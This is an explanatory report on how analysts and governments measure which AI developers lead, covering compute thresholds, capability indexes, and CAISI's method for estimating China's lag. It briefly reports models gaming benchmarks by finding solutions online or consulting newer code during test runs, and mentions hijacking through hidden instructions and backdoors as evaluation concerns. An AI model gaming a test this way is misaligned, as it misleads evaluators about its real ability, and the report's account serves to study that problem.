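# Tracking who leads in AI capability, and what security policy does with the answer

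## What the frontier of AI means and who is on it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any model has reached at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer legal questions and search for security flaws, while older AI programs did one job each. The label is temporary. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the field when it came out in March 2023, but by the end of 2025 even small, cheap models outscored it.

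Only a handful of organisations can build a frontier model, according to *Leading AI companies* by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases on AI models, chips and firms. Governments want to know which organisations these are, how far the rest trail them and who might join them. Officials use the answers to judge when hostile states and criminals will have dangerous capabilities, and to decide on export controls, warnings to network defenders and agreements between rivals. Two public bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), do part of the measuring. Much of the published evidence comes from private analysts such as Epoch AI and the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which combine a model's results on many tests into one score, called a capability index.

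### How developers train a frontier model

A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set these numbers in two stages. In pre-training, a program feeds the model huge amounts of text and adjusts the weights after each wrong guess about what comes next. Post-training shapes the model's skills and behaviour. The model learns from example answers, or through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts mathematics and programming problems and an automatic checker rewards successful attempts. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in both stages, which analysts count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, likens compute to the number of bead movements on an abacus.

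The balance between pre-training and post-training has shifted, which matters for any definition of the frontier based on training compute. Until recently, most developers used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, researchers found post-training methods, used in "reasoning models", that gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result with $20 million of pre-training and no extra post-training. Developers can also improve results after training by letting the model compute for longer on each question, which does not count as training compute.

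A frontier developer is an organisation that trains frontier models itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent inspection of AI companies, also includes firms that significantly extend what an existing frontier model can do, through further training or major additions such as the use of software tools. It excludes the many more companies that only build products on other people's models. Nearly all frontier developers are businesses, though a government or a non-profit could be one.

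### Open, closed and unreleased models

When training ends, the developer decides who gets the weights. If it publishes them, the model is open-weight, which means anyone with enough hardware can run it, retrain it or strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Open-weight is a weaker term than open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. With a closed model, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls. Users send requests to a service, and the developer can monitor or refuse those requests, or cut a customer off. Only the developer's staff, or a few selected partners, can use an unreleased model.

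Models move between these categories. The Chinese company Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights on 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). For those twelve days, the model was in practice closed. Mozilla labels such cases separately as "weights promised, not shipped".

### Where to draw the line

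One way to define the frontier is by distance from the best model. Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model or system as frontier if it does at least as well as the best one of a year ago across a wide range of capability tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly requires a model to outperform every model that has been widely deployed for a year or more. This kind of definition suits research and auditing because it is based on what models can do and needs no amendment as they improve.

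A one-year rule, which counts a model as frontier if it at least matches the best model of a year earlier, can give odd results. The slower the progress, the closer a rival must be to the leader to qualify. China's place on the frontier has also depended on the cutoff. In Epoch AI's data from 2023 onwards, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average but by 14 months at the widest, when a one-year rule would have left China with no frontier model.

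Rankings also depend on the choice of tests. On 24 October 2026 Franzen reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index. Three days later Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the index's tests and put most of the weight on tests with private questions or answers. Kimi then stood 11 points below GPT-6 Astra, and the gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. A definition by distance also doesn't cover unreleased models that outsiders cannot test, and it misses specialised ones. Brundage and colleagues concede that a model trained on biological data might do badly on general tests and still be dangerous, and they suggest separate thresholds for particular risks as a possible remedy.

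Lawmakers have preferred to define the frontier by training compute, which a developer can estimate before training starts. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the count. A developer above the threshold must publish a report with each new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. If its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million, it must publish a safety framework, protect unreleased weights and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

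The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵, and presumes that a model above it has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. A provider can contest this by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk, as the law blog Technology's Legal Edge explained in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and it can amend the threshold itself, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.

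Readers can check how well these numbers pick out the leading models, because Epoch AI publishes compute estimates next to scores on its own capability index.

| Model and release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence in estimate | Index score | EU line (10²⁵) | California line (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | confident | 139.3 | below | below |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | likely | 138.7 | above | above |
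| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | speculative | 147.4 | above | above |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | speculative | 150.0 | above | below |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | likely | 145.1 | below | below |

The two compute thresholds do not track capability very well. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, falls below both. Yet it scored nine points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released seven months earlier, so a one-year rule would very probably have included it. It also matched Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, within the margin of error, although Grok 3 took nearly ninety times as much compute. GPT-5, the best model at its release, falls between the two thresholds, while Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored lower.

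The compute estimates are uncertain. GPT-5 would cross California's threshold if its true figure were a little over one and a half times the estimate. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when checked against models with known compute. A developer can also use a large model to write training material for a smaller one, and Epoch AI leaves open whether the large model's compute should then count towards the smaller one's total. I would not expect a regulator to settle the status of a model near a threshold without the developer's own records, so a statute that relies on such a figure depends on disclosure.

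Fixed compute thresholds also cover more and more models that are not leading. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had found 33 models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, including the ageing GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Saudi Aramco's Metabrain, and could not rule out another 22. Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10²⁶ FLOP, and it projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California's law provides for a yearly review of its definitions, starting in January 2027, but the reviewing department can only make recommendations to the legislature. Unlike the Commission, the state also cannot designate a capable model that falls below the threshold, such as R1.

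A third approach defines the frontier by capability, without setting a number. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November report for the World Internet Conference with Chinese and European contributors, defines frontier AI as models "at the frontier of capability in general-purpose or specialized domains", together with the agents and robots that run on them. The report rejects fixed thresholds for compute or model size, and lets the boundary vary with a system's tools and permissions. This definition includes specialised biology models and efficient newcomers. It works for a broad survey of risks, or for talks between governments that would not agree on a figure. It is nearly circular as a legal test, because companies cannot use it to tell whether they are covered.

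Lists based on judgement show how hard it is to decide which models are on the frontier. In May 2026, Sexton named seven frontier models, including DeepSeek V4 and the French company Mistral's Large 3, but not Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. A month later, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Kimi K2.6 one point behind DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Who was on the frontier in December 2026

Three American companies had the highest-ranked models among those with public scores. The figures below come from the Artificial Analysis index, as reported in its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* for Anthropic, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) for OpenAI and Google, and the October edition for Moonshot.

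| Developer | Country | Model | Score | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 (November) | closed |
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-6.2 Astra | about 62 (17 November) | closed |
| Google | United States | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 (17 November) | closed |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 (27 October) | open-weight |

These positions change fast. Google's best model scored 50 on 27 October and 60 three weeks later, and the company has since released another model, Gemini 4 Neon. Meta, xAI and Amazon also train large models, but none had one in the top four in mid-November.

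In China, DeepSeek and Z.ai were closest to Moonshot. In late October, their models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, led the open-weight models whose weights were already out. Franzen also names the phone maker Xiaomi as a rival. By 3 December, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as the strongest open-weight model and put it 93 days behind the closed frontier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used earlier frontier scores to work this out. China is therefore on the frontier by a one-year rule, but not by the strict standard of holding first place, which it has not done at any time since 2023.

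Most states have no frontier developer. The seven models on Sexton's list come from five American companies, one Chinese and one French, and including the French company is generous. Epoch AI credits Google DeepMind's models to both the United States and Britain. Russia, Iran and North Korea have no company on the list, and neither do Japan, India or Germany. Having a national model does not by itself put a country at the frontier. A Swiss public consortium has trained one on public supercomputers, according to Mozilla, but it is far behind the leaders.

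### Four meanings of "who leads"

Who leads in AI depends on whether one is comparing models, companies, countries or the people able to use a capability.

Which model leads depends on the task. Claude Fable 5.2 is first on the Artificial Analysis index, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including cybersecurity, biology and chip design, but rates it poor at software engineering. Government testers need rankings by dangerous capability to decide which models to examine first and for what, since an overall score can hide a strength or weakness in the field that concerns them. Open-weight models, for example, have trailed closed ones by about four months on Epoch AI's general index since January 2026, but by six to seven months on its cyber index.

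The company with the best public model may not be the leader, because a rival may have a stronger one in-house. Decisions about whom to inspect, whose weights need protection from theft, and who must report incidents should be made at the company level. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole organisations because a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. California's rules on internal use reflect similar reasoning.

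The United States has built every model that has ranked first since 2023, while China has the strongest model that anyone can download. Export controls on chips are based on the American lead and the belief that it is worth protecting. Governments that worry about depending on foreign technology, or about what their adversaries can run on their own machines, have to consider China's lead in downloadable models. Rivals negotiating an agreement need to consider both leads, since each side will want to know what it would give up by slowing down.

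The most capable model may not be available to use. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 led the index by four points but was unavailable, and Artificial Analysis noted that the best model anyone could use was Claude Opus 4.8. Open weights have the opposite effect, because they let a state or a criminal group with no developer of its own run a model a few months behind the best. Warnings to defenders and deadlines for security fixes depend on this access. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a finding that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits after the fixes were published but before users received the update. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so a browser maker has to plan its releases around what that model can do, even though several closed models rank above it.

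## How a lag in months is calculated, shown on DeepSeek V4 Pro

To calculate how many months one developer lags another, an analyst needs a score for each model and the date the leaders first reached each score. CAISI made this calculation for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that became available on 23 April 2026 (ChinaTalk, *DeepSeek V4*). On 1 May, CAISI (2026) reported that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and lagged the frontier by about eight months. DeepSeek's own test results implied a lag of about two months.

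### From test results to a score

CAISI adapted Item Response Theory (IRT), a method that psychologists developed for scoring exams. A student who gets 70% on a hard exam may be more capable than one who gets 85% on an easy exam. But examiners can only tell which exam was harder if they know something about the students who took each one. IRT estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. CAISI treats AI models as the students and each task in its benchmarks, or standard tests, as a question.

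In the simple version that CAISI uses, each model has a single capability, θ, and each task a single difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between them:

P(success) = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 73% if its capability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units higher.

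CAISI cannot observe θ or δ directly, so it estimates them from the results of 35 models on the tasks in 16 benchmarks. It finds the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce the models' successes and failures. Tasks that only the strongest models solve come out as difficult. The benchmarks cover five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics). CAISI gives each domain equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. Otherwise, a software test with 489 problems would affect the estimates far more than a mathematics test with 30.

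If every model had attempted every task, this procedure would rank them in the same order as a weighted count of the tasks they solved. IRT is useful because the table has gaps. CAISI lists results for V4 Pro on only nine benchmarks, and the fit also uses older tests that connect new models with their predecessors. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) even scored a model from one benchmark, though with a wider margin of error. But the gaps are not random. A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab points out that newer models tend to be more capable, so the pattern of missing results carries information that an analyst has to allow for. CAISI's reports on V4 Pro and on GLM-5.2, a later model from Z.ai, do not explain how it did so.

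CAISI then converts the capabilities into points resembling the Elo ratings of chess players. Every 400 points a model gains multiplies its odds of success on a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. Only the gaps matter, since adding 100 points to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged.

V4 Pro scored 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The gap of 460 points multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. Take a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. Dividing 9 by 14.1 gives V4 Pro odds of 0.64 to 1, a success rate of about 39%. The same gap looks quite different on easier and harder tasks:

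| GPT-5.5's chance of success | V4 Pro's predicted chance |
|---|---|
| 99% | 88% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 50% | 7% |

Readers therefore can't tell much about the gap in capability between two models from their overall benchmark percentages without also knowing how hard the tasks are. If nearly all the tasks are easy for both models, their scores will be similar even when the gap is wide.

### From points to months

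CAISI plots each model's points against its release date and draws one trend line for the United States and another for China. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a July report that used the same approach, explains how the lines are drawn. Each line is based only on models that scored higher than every earlier model from the same country. The lines start with OpenAI's o1, when leading models began to support reasoning, and CAISI uses least-squares regression to find the straight line that best fits each country's data.

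The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines, or how much earlier the American line reached a given score. In May, CAISI estimated it at roughly eight months. A direct comparison gave the same result, because V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

CAISI does not state the slope of the American trend line, but it can be roughly estimated from CAISI's figures. If GPT-5.5 lies on the line and 460 points correspond to eight months, American models were gaining about 58 points a month. At that rate, the odds of solving a given task rise tenfold every seven months. Individual releases can be far from the trend. GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 261 points more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a gain that would take four and a half months at the average pace. This is why CAISI fits a line instead of measuring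 from the newest American model.

CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of 28 points, which changes the eight-month estimate by only about half a month. The slope of the line matters more. With the same 460-point gap, the lag would be about nine months if the line rose by 50 points a month, and six and a half if it rose by 70. So if American progress speeds up, the lag in months can shrink while the difference in capability stays the same. These margins don't include uncertainty from the choice of tests, and the calculation also ignores any time a developer used a model internally before release.

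### Where V4 Pro fell behind

CAISI published V4 Pro's results alongside those of three American models, including GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper OpenAI model. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, except for the last row, which shows their overall points.

| Domain | Test | Access to tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | public | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimated) |
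| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | public | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | private | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | public | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | public | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | semi-private | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | public | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | public | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
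| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | public | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Overall points | | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

In mathematics, V4 Pro was nearly level with GPT-5.5 and ahead of Opus 4.6 on all three tests. The tests use high-school competition problems, and every model in the table solved at least 90% of them, so they are too easy to show which of the leading models is better at harder mathematics. OTIS-AIME has only 30 problems, so the three-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 is a single problem.

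The large gaps were on other benchmarks. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 34 points on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and by 33 on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. The gap was 39 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking challenges. CAISI had V4 Pro's results for only some of those challenges and used the statistical model, IRT, to estimate its score.

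V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the five science and mathematics tests and came within a point on the fifth, but lost on all four of the others. CAISI's one-number model cannot represent a developer that is strong at exam questions and weak at long tasks with software tools. It places V4 Pro 199 points below Opus 4.6 overall, which understates V4 Pro's ability on exam questions and overstates it on long tasks.

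### Why DeepSeek's own results implied two months

CAISI inferred a two-month lag from the scores DeepSeek published, on which V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both roughly two months old. DeepSeek never claimed so short a lag itself. Its technical report, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, estimated that V4 trailed the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The Council on Foreign Relations analysis *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* found that estimate broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months, while ChinaTalk's writers thought the gap felt larger than DeepSeek admitted.

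Inflated scores do not explain the disagreement. DeepSeek reported 90.1% on GPQA-Diamond, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*, and CAISI measured 90%. CAISI had reproduced that result to make sure it was running the model properly. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real faults in published software, DeepSeek reported 80.6% and CAISI measured 74%. But CAISI's scores on this test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, supporting software and the amount of text a model may process.

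The difference came from the choice of tests. DeepSeek featured several programming and mathematics benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench and Apex Shortlist, on which V4 Pro beat every rival it listed. It also reported a weak result on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall, where V4 Pro scored 57.9% against 75.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it did not report results for PortBench, CTF-Archive-Diamond or the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, where CAISI found the widest gaps. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them based on V4 Pro's scores.

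The eight-month lag depends heavily on those three tests. In a December 2025 report, CAISI published scores for GPT-5, the model it later judged level with V4 Pro. V4 Pro did better on all four tests that appear in both reports: 74% against 63% on SWE-Bench Verified, 90% against 87% on GPQA, 96% against 92% on SMT and 97% against 92% on OTIS-AIME. CAISI may have changed its set-up between the reports, which would affect the software test most. Even so, a comparison on these four tests alone would have put V4 Pro ahead of GPT-5 and made its lag shorter than eight months.

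Private tests are meant to guard against contamination, in which a model has seen the answers during training or looks them up during the test. CAISI searched its logs for models looking up answers and found that they had succeeded by finding solutions online in at least 0.3% of Cybench runs, and by consulting newer versions of the code in at least 0.1% of SWE-Bench Verified runs. These rates are far too low to produce the gaps in the table. Contamination during training is harder to detect, but a model that scores well on a public software test and poorly on a private one gives reason to suspect it.

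However, the private PortBench seems to separate the strongest models from the rest more sharply than the public SWE-Bench Verified does, wherever the models come from. V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified and 34 behind on PortBench. OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 mini was 8 points behind on SWE-Bench Verified and 37 behind on PortBench. These figures don't suggest that DeepSeek had trained on test answers.

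### Can anyone check the eight months?

Nobody outside CAISI can inspect the PortBench tasks, so readers have to trust that the tasks are fair and the grading works. CAISI's July report only outlines the test, in which a model's score is the share of hidden checks that its rewritten program passes. Guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, suggests more openness, noting that evaluators can share transcripts, or data on a representative subset of tasks, and still keep a secret test set. Either would let outsiders look for errors.

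But the eight-month figure also draws on other tests. V4 Pro was behind by similar margins on ARC-AGI-2, which was built by an outside body, the ARC Prize Foundation, and on the hacking challenges, which are public. Because V4 Pro is open-weight, outsiders can also repeat the public tests on it. CAISI ran the model on rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings.

The choice of domains and weights is harder to defend. ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract-reasoning test in V4 Pro's results, so that one test counts as much as all the tests in mathematics, where V4 Pro did best. An analyst who gave more weight to scientific work would find a shorter lag, and one who gave more weight to software agents would find a longer one. CAISI has defended its formula as simple and good at predicting results, but its May report gives no reason for choosing these five domains or for counting them equally.

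CAISI itself made different choices in its July report, where it dropped abstract reasoning, kept the other four domains and added a cybersecurity test, ExploitBench. On that basis it found Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, which makes the lag six months. The model, the tests and the method of comparison had all changed, so the two results don't show that China gained two months between April and June.

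Measurements by others are the best check on CAISI's estimate. The average Chinese lag is seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from a different set of tests, close to CAISI's eight. In cybersecurity alone, UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the leaders. These analysts share some public benchmarks and the same published models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from wholly separate data, but it still suggests that CAISI's secret tests are unlikely to have created the lag. For V4 Pro, four to nine months, depending on the task, would be a fairer summary than eight.

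### A government grading its rivals

According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025. The next month, the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan. In the passage that Khanna (2026) quotes, the plan directed CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and, where appropriate, publish evaluations of them "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". That passage does not mention capability or a lag in months.

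The centre compares capabilities as part of a broader remit. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the abilities of American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign models, the state of international competition, and weaknesses such as hidden backdoors. The page uses the centre's newest name, which follows President Trump's order to rename AI "super intelligence". Dinner (2026) covers that order in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*.

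CAISI published its first report under the plan on 30 September 2025, comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The release did not convert the performance gap into months.

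The second report covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. CAISI ranked it as the best Chinese model so far, but below GPT-5 and the older Claude Opus 4 on agentic cybersecurity and software tasks. It called the gain over DeepSeek V3.1 modest. That description fits the results on Cybench, a cybersecurity test where both models scored 40%, better than the results on CVE-Bench, another cybersecurity test, where Kimi scored 51% and DeepSeek 37%. CAISI again gave no lag in months. It also found Kimi heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English.

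There are good reasons to doubt CAISI's neutrality. In the September release, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and CAISI's official tasks include helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. An evaluator with such goals could skew its results through many small decisions, such as which American models to compare or which domains to count.

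Some of CAISI's findings have favored Chinese models, though. In September 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but by May 2026 it had reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven tests where it compared costs. It also found that GLM-5.2 was probably better than other open-weight models at resisting hijacking, in which hidden instructions turn a model against its user. DeepSeek itself conceded a lag of up to six months, so both sides agree on who leads and differ by a few months on how far behind V4 Pro is.

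Political control over publication is a more serious problem than any sign of bias in the scores. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while they implemented a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The centre published its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July. An administration that can stop and restart reports can also withhold the ones it dislikes, and readers could not tell that the published lags had been selected.

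CAISI ran censorship tests on earlier Chinese models, but neither the V4 Pro evaluation nor the GLM-5.2 report includes them. In August, Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked Lutnick whether CAISI would resume the tests, since the Action Plan had explicitly ordered them.

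## Why rankings of Kimi K3 disagreed

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, eleven weeks after CAISI put the best Chinese model about eight months behind the American leaders. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Moonshot sold access to it at once and promised the weights by 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* opened with the line "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) concluded from the first day of test results that they had not. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3 was far behind the leading models at cyberattack tasks.

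The strongest publicly available American models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then five weeks old, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then one week old. Anthropic's earlier flagship, Claude Opus 4.8, had come out in late May.

| Measure | Basis | Kimi K3's result |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own comparison | 35 benchmarks | ahead of Fable 5 on 12, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, Opus 4.8 on 30 |
| Arena, web development | users' votes | first, 44 points ahead of Fable 5 |
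| Arena, text | users' votes | level with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Artificial Analysis index | weighted average of nine tests | 57 points, third place |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | statistical model of many tests | about 155.5 (scaling01's estimate), level with American models from February |
| UK AISI and CAISI | cyber tests | far below the leading models, above GLM-5.2 |

### Moonshot's 35 benchmarks

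Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) states that the model's overall performance trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and lists "a noticeable gap in user experience" among the model's limitations. Some coverage omitted that caveat. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reported a claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable 5 and "substantially outperformed" GPT-5.6 Sol. In Moonshot's announcement, those words describe a single experiment in which each model had up to 24 hours to speed up low-level programs for AI chips.

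The win counts in the table come from scaling01, who also looked at what the 35 benchmarks cover. Twelve test vision and twelve test agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out with software tools. Eight test programming and three test knowledge and reasoning. None covers cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or very long documents, and none is a serious test of mathematics. Five appear twice, once with tools and once without, so they get double weight in the win counts.

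A count of wins also doesn't show how large they were. K3 beat Fable 5 on a spreadsheet test, 34.8 to 34.7, but lost to it on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, 43.5 to 53.3.

The test conditions favoured K3 slightly in places. Moonshot usually ran K3 in its own agent software, ran rivals in other software, and copied some of the rivals' scores from public leaderboards. The choice of software hardly affected K3's result on DeepSWE, a programming test, where it scored 67.5 in Moonshot's software and 67.3 in a neutral program. On BrowseComp, a web research test, K3 took sole first place with the help of a technique that condenses earlier material during a long search. It scored 91.2 with the technique and 90.4 without it, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 was also tested as the product customers could buy, so in at least some of the tests Opus 4.8 answered any request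 that Fable 5 refused on policy grounds.

None of this amounts to rigging. Moonshot wrote three of the 35 tests, and K3 came second on all three. In his newsletter Interconnects, Nathan Lambert called K3 "a true frontier model" (*Kimi K3*). He has also written there that he presumes the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones do, because they want to be seen as close behind the leaders. He thinks it would be naive to explain their results by that alone, but he notes that open-weight models are still very far behind on less familiar tests, such as the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

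### Arena's votes and the "2.7%" gap

Arena shows users two answers to the same request without naming the models, and users vote for the one they prefer. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, which means coding the visible part of a website. This result was the main evidence for the claim that the American lead had disappeared.

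Arena turns the votes into Elo ratings. The difference between two ratings predicts how often voters will choose one model over the other:

P(voter prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400))

Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* gives ratings of 1,678 for K3 and 1,634 for Fable 5 in web development. By this formula, K3's 44-point lead puts it first on the leaderboard but means that voters choose it over Fable 5 in only about 56% of direct comparisons. The ranking also depends on what voters can judge by looking. They can see which web page is more attractive, but few would spot a security flaw in its code or check a difficult proof.

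A few months earlier, a report of near-parity was based on a gap of nearly the same size, that time with an American model ahead. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) covered Stanford University's yearly AI Index survey. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, by 2.7%, or about 39 points.

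The percentage has no meaning, because the zero of an Elo scale is arbitrary and, as with CAISI's points, only the gaps matter. The American lead would shrink to 1.6% if Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, and grow to 8.4% if it subtracted 1,000. The 39-point gap implies that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

The AI Index also compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o1 in February 2025, when the Chinese model was 0.4% behind. That is about six points, which means voters would prefer o1 about 51% of the time. The gap in votes therefore widened between those two dates. None of these figures gives a lag in months or measures ability directly. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that Elo ratings give the chances of beating a particular opponent and don't translate into units of skill.

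### A weighted average and a capability scale

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a score of 57 on 17 July, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The index is a weighted average, with weights the firm chooses in advance. Artificial Analysis (2026) had introduced the version it used for K3 in June, and three tests of agentic work made up half of the score. The most heavily weighted of these, at 20% of the score, compares models on professional tasks such as writing reports. K3 did well on that test, with a rating of 1,668, compared with 1,600 for Opus 4.8 and 1,760 for Fable 5.

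The weights determine how much a weakness lowers a model's score. On the firm's test of factual recall, K3 answered 46% of questions correctly, up from 33% for Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K2.6. Its hallucination rate, which is how often it gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, also rose, from 39% to 51%. Accuracy counted for 8% of the index and avoiding hallucination for 4%, so the higher accuracy added about one point to K3's score and the higher hallucination rate removed about half a point. A user who needs a model that declines to answer rather than guess might reverse those weights and rank K3 lower.

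Points also can't be compared between versions of the index. Fable 5 scored 60 in June. After Artificial Analysis brought in harder tests and more private ones, the same model scored 50.

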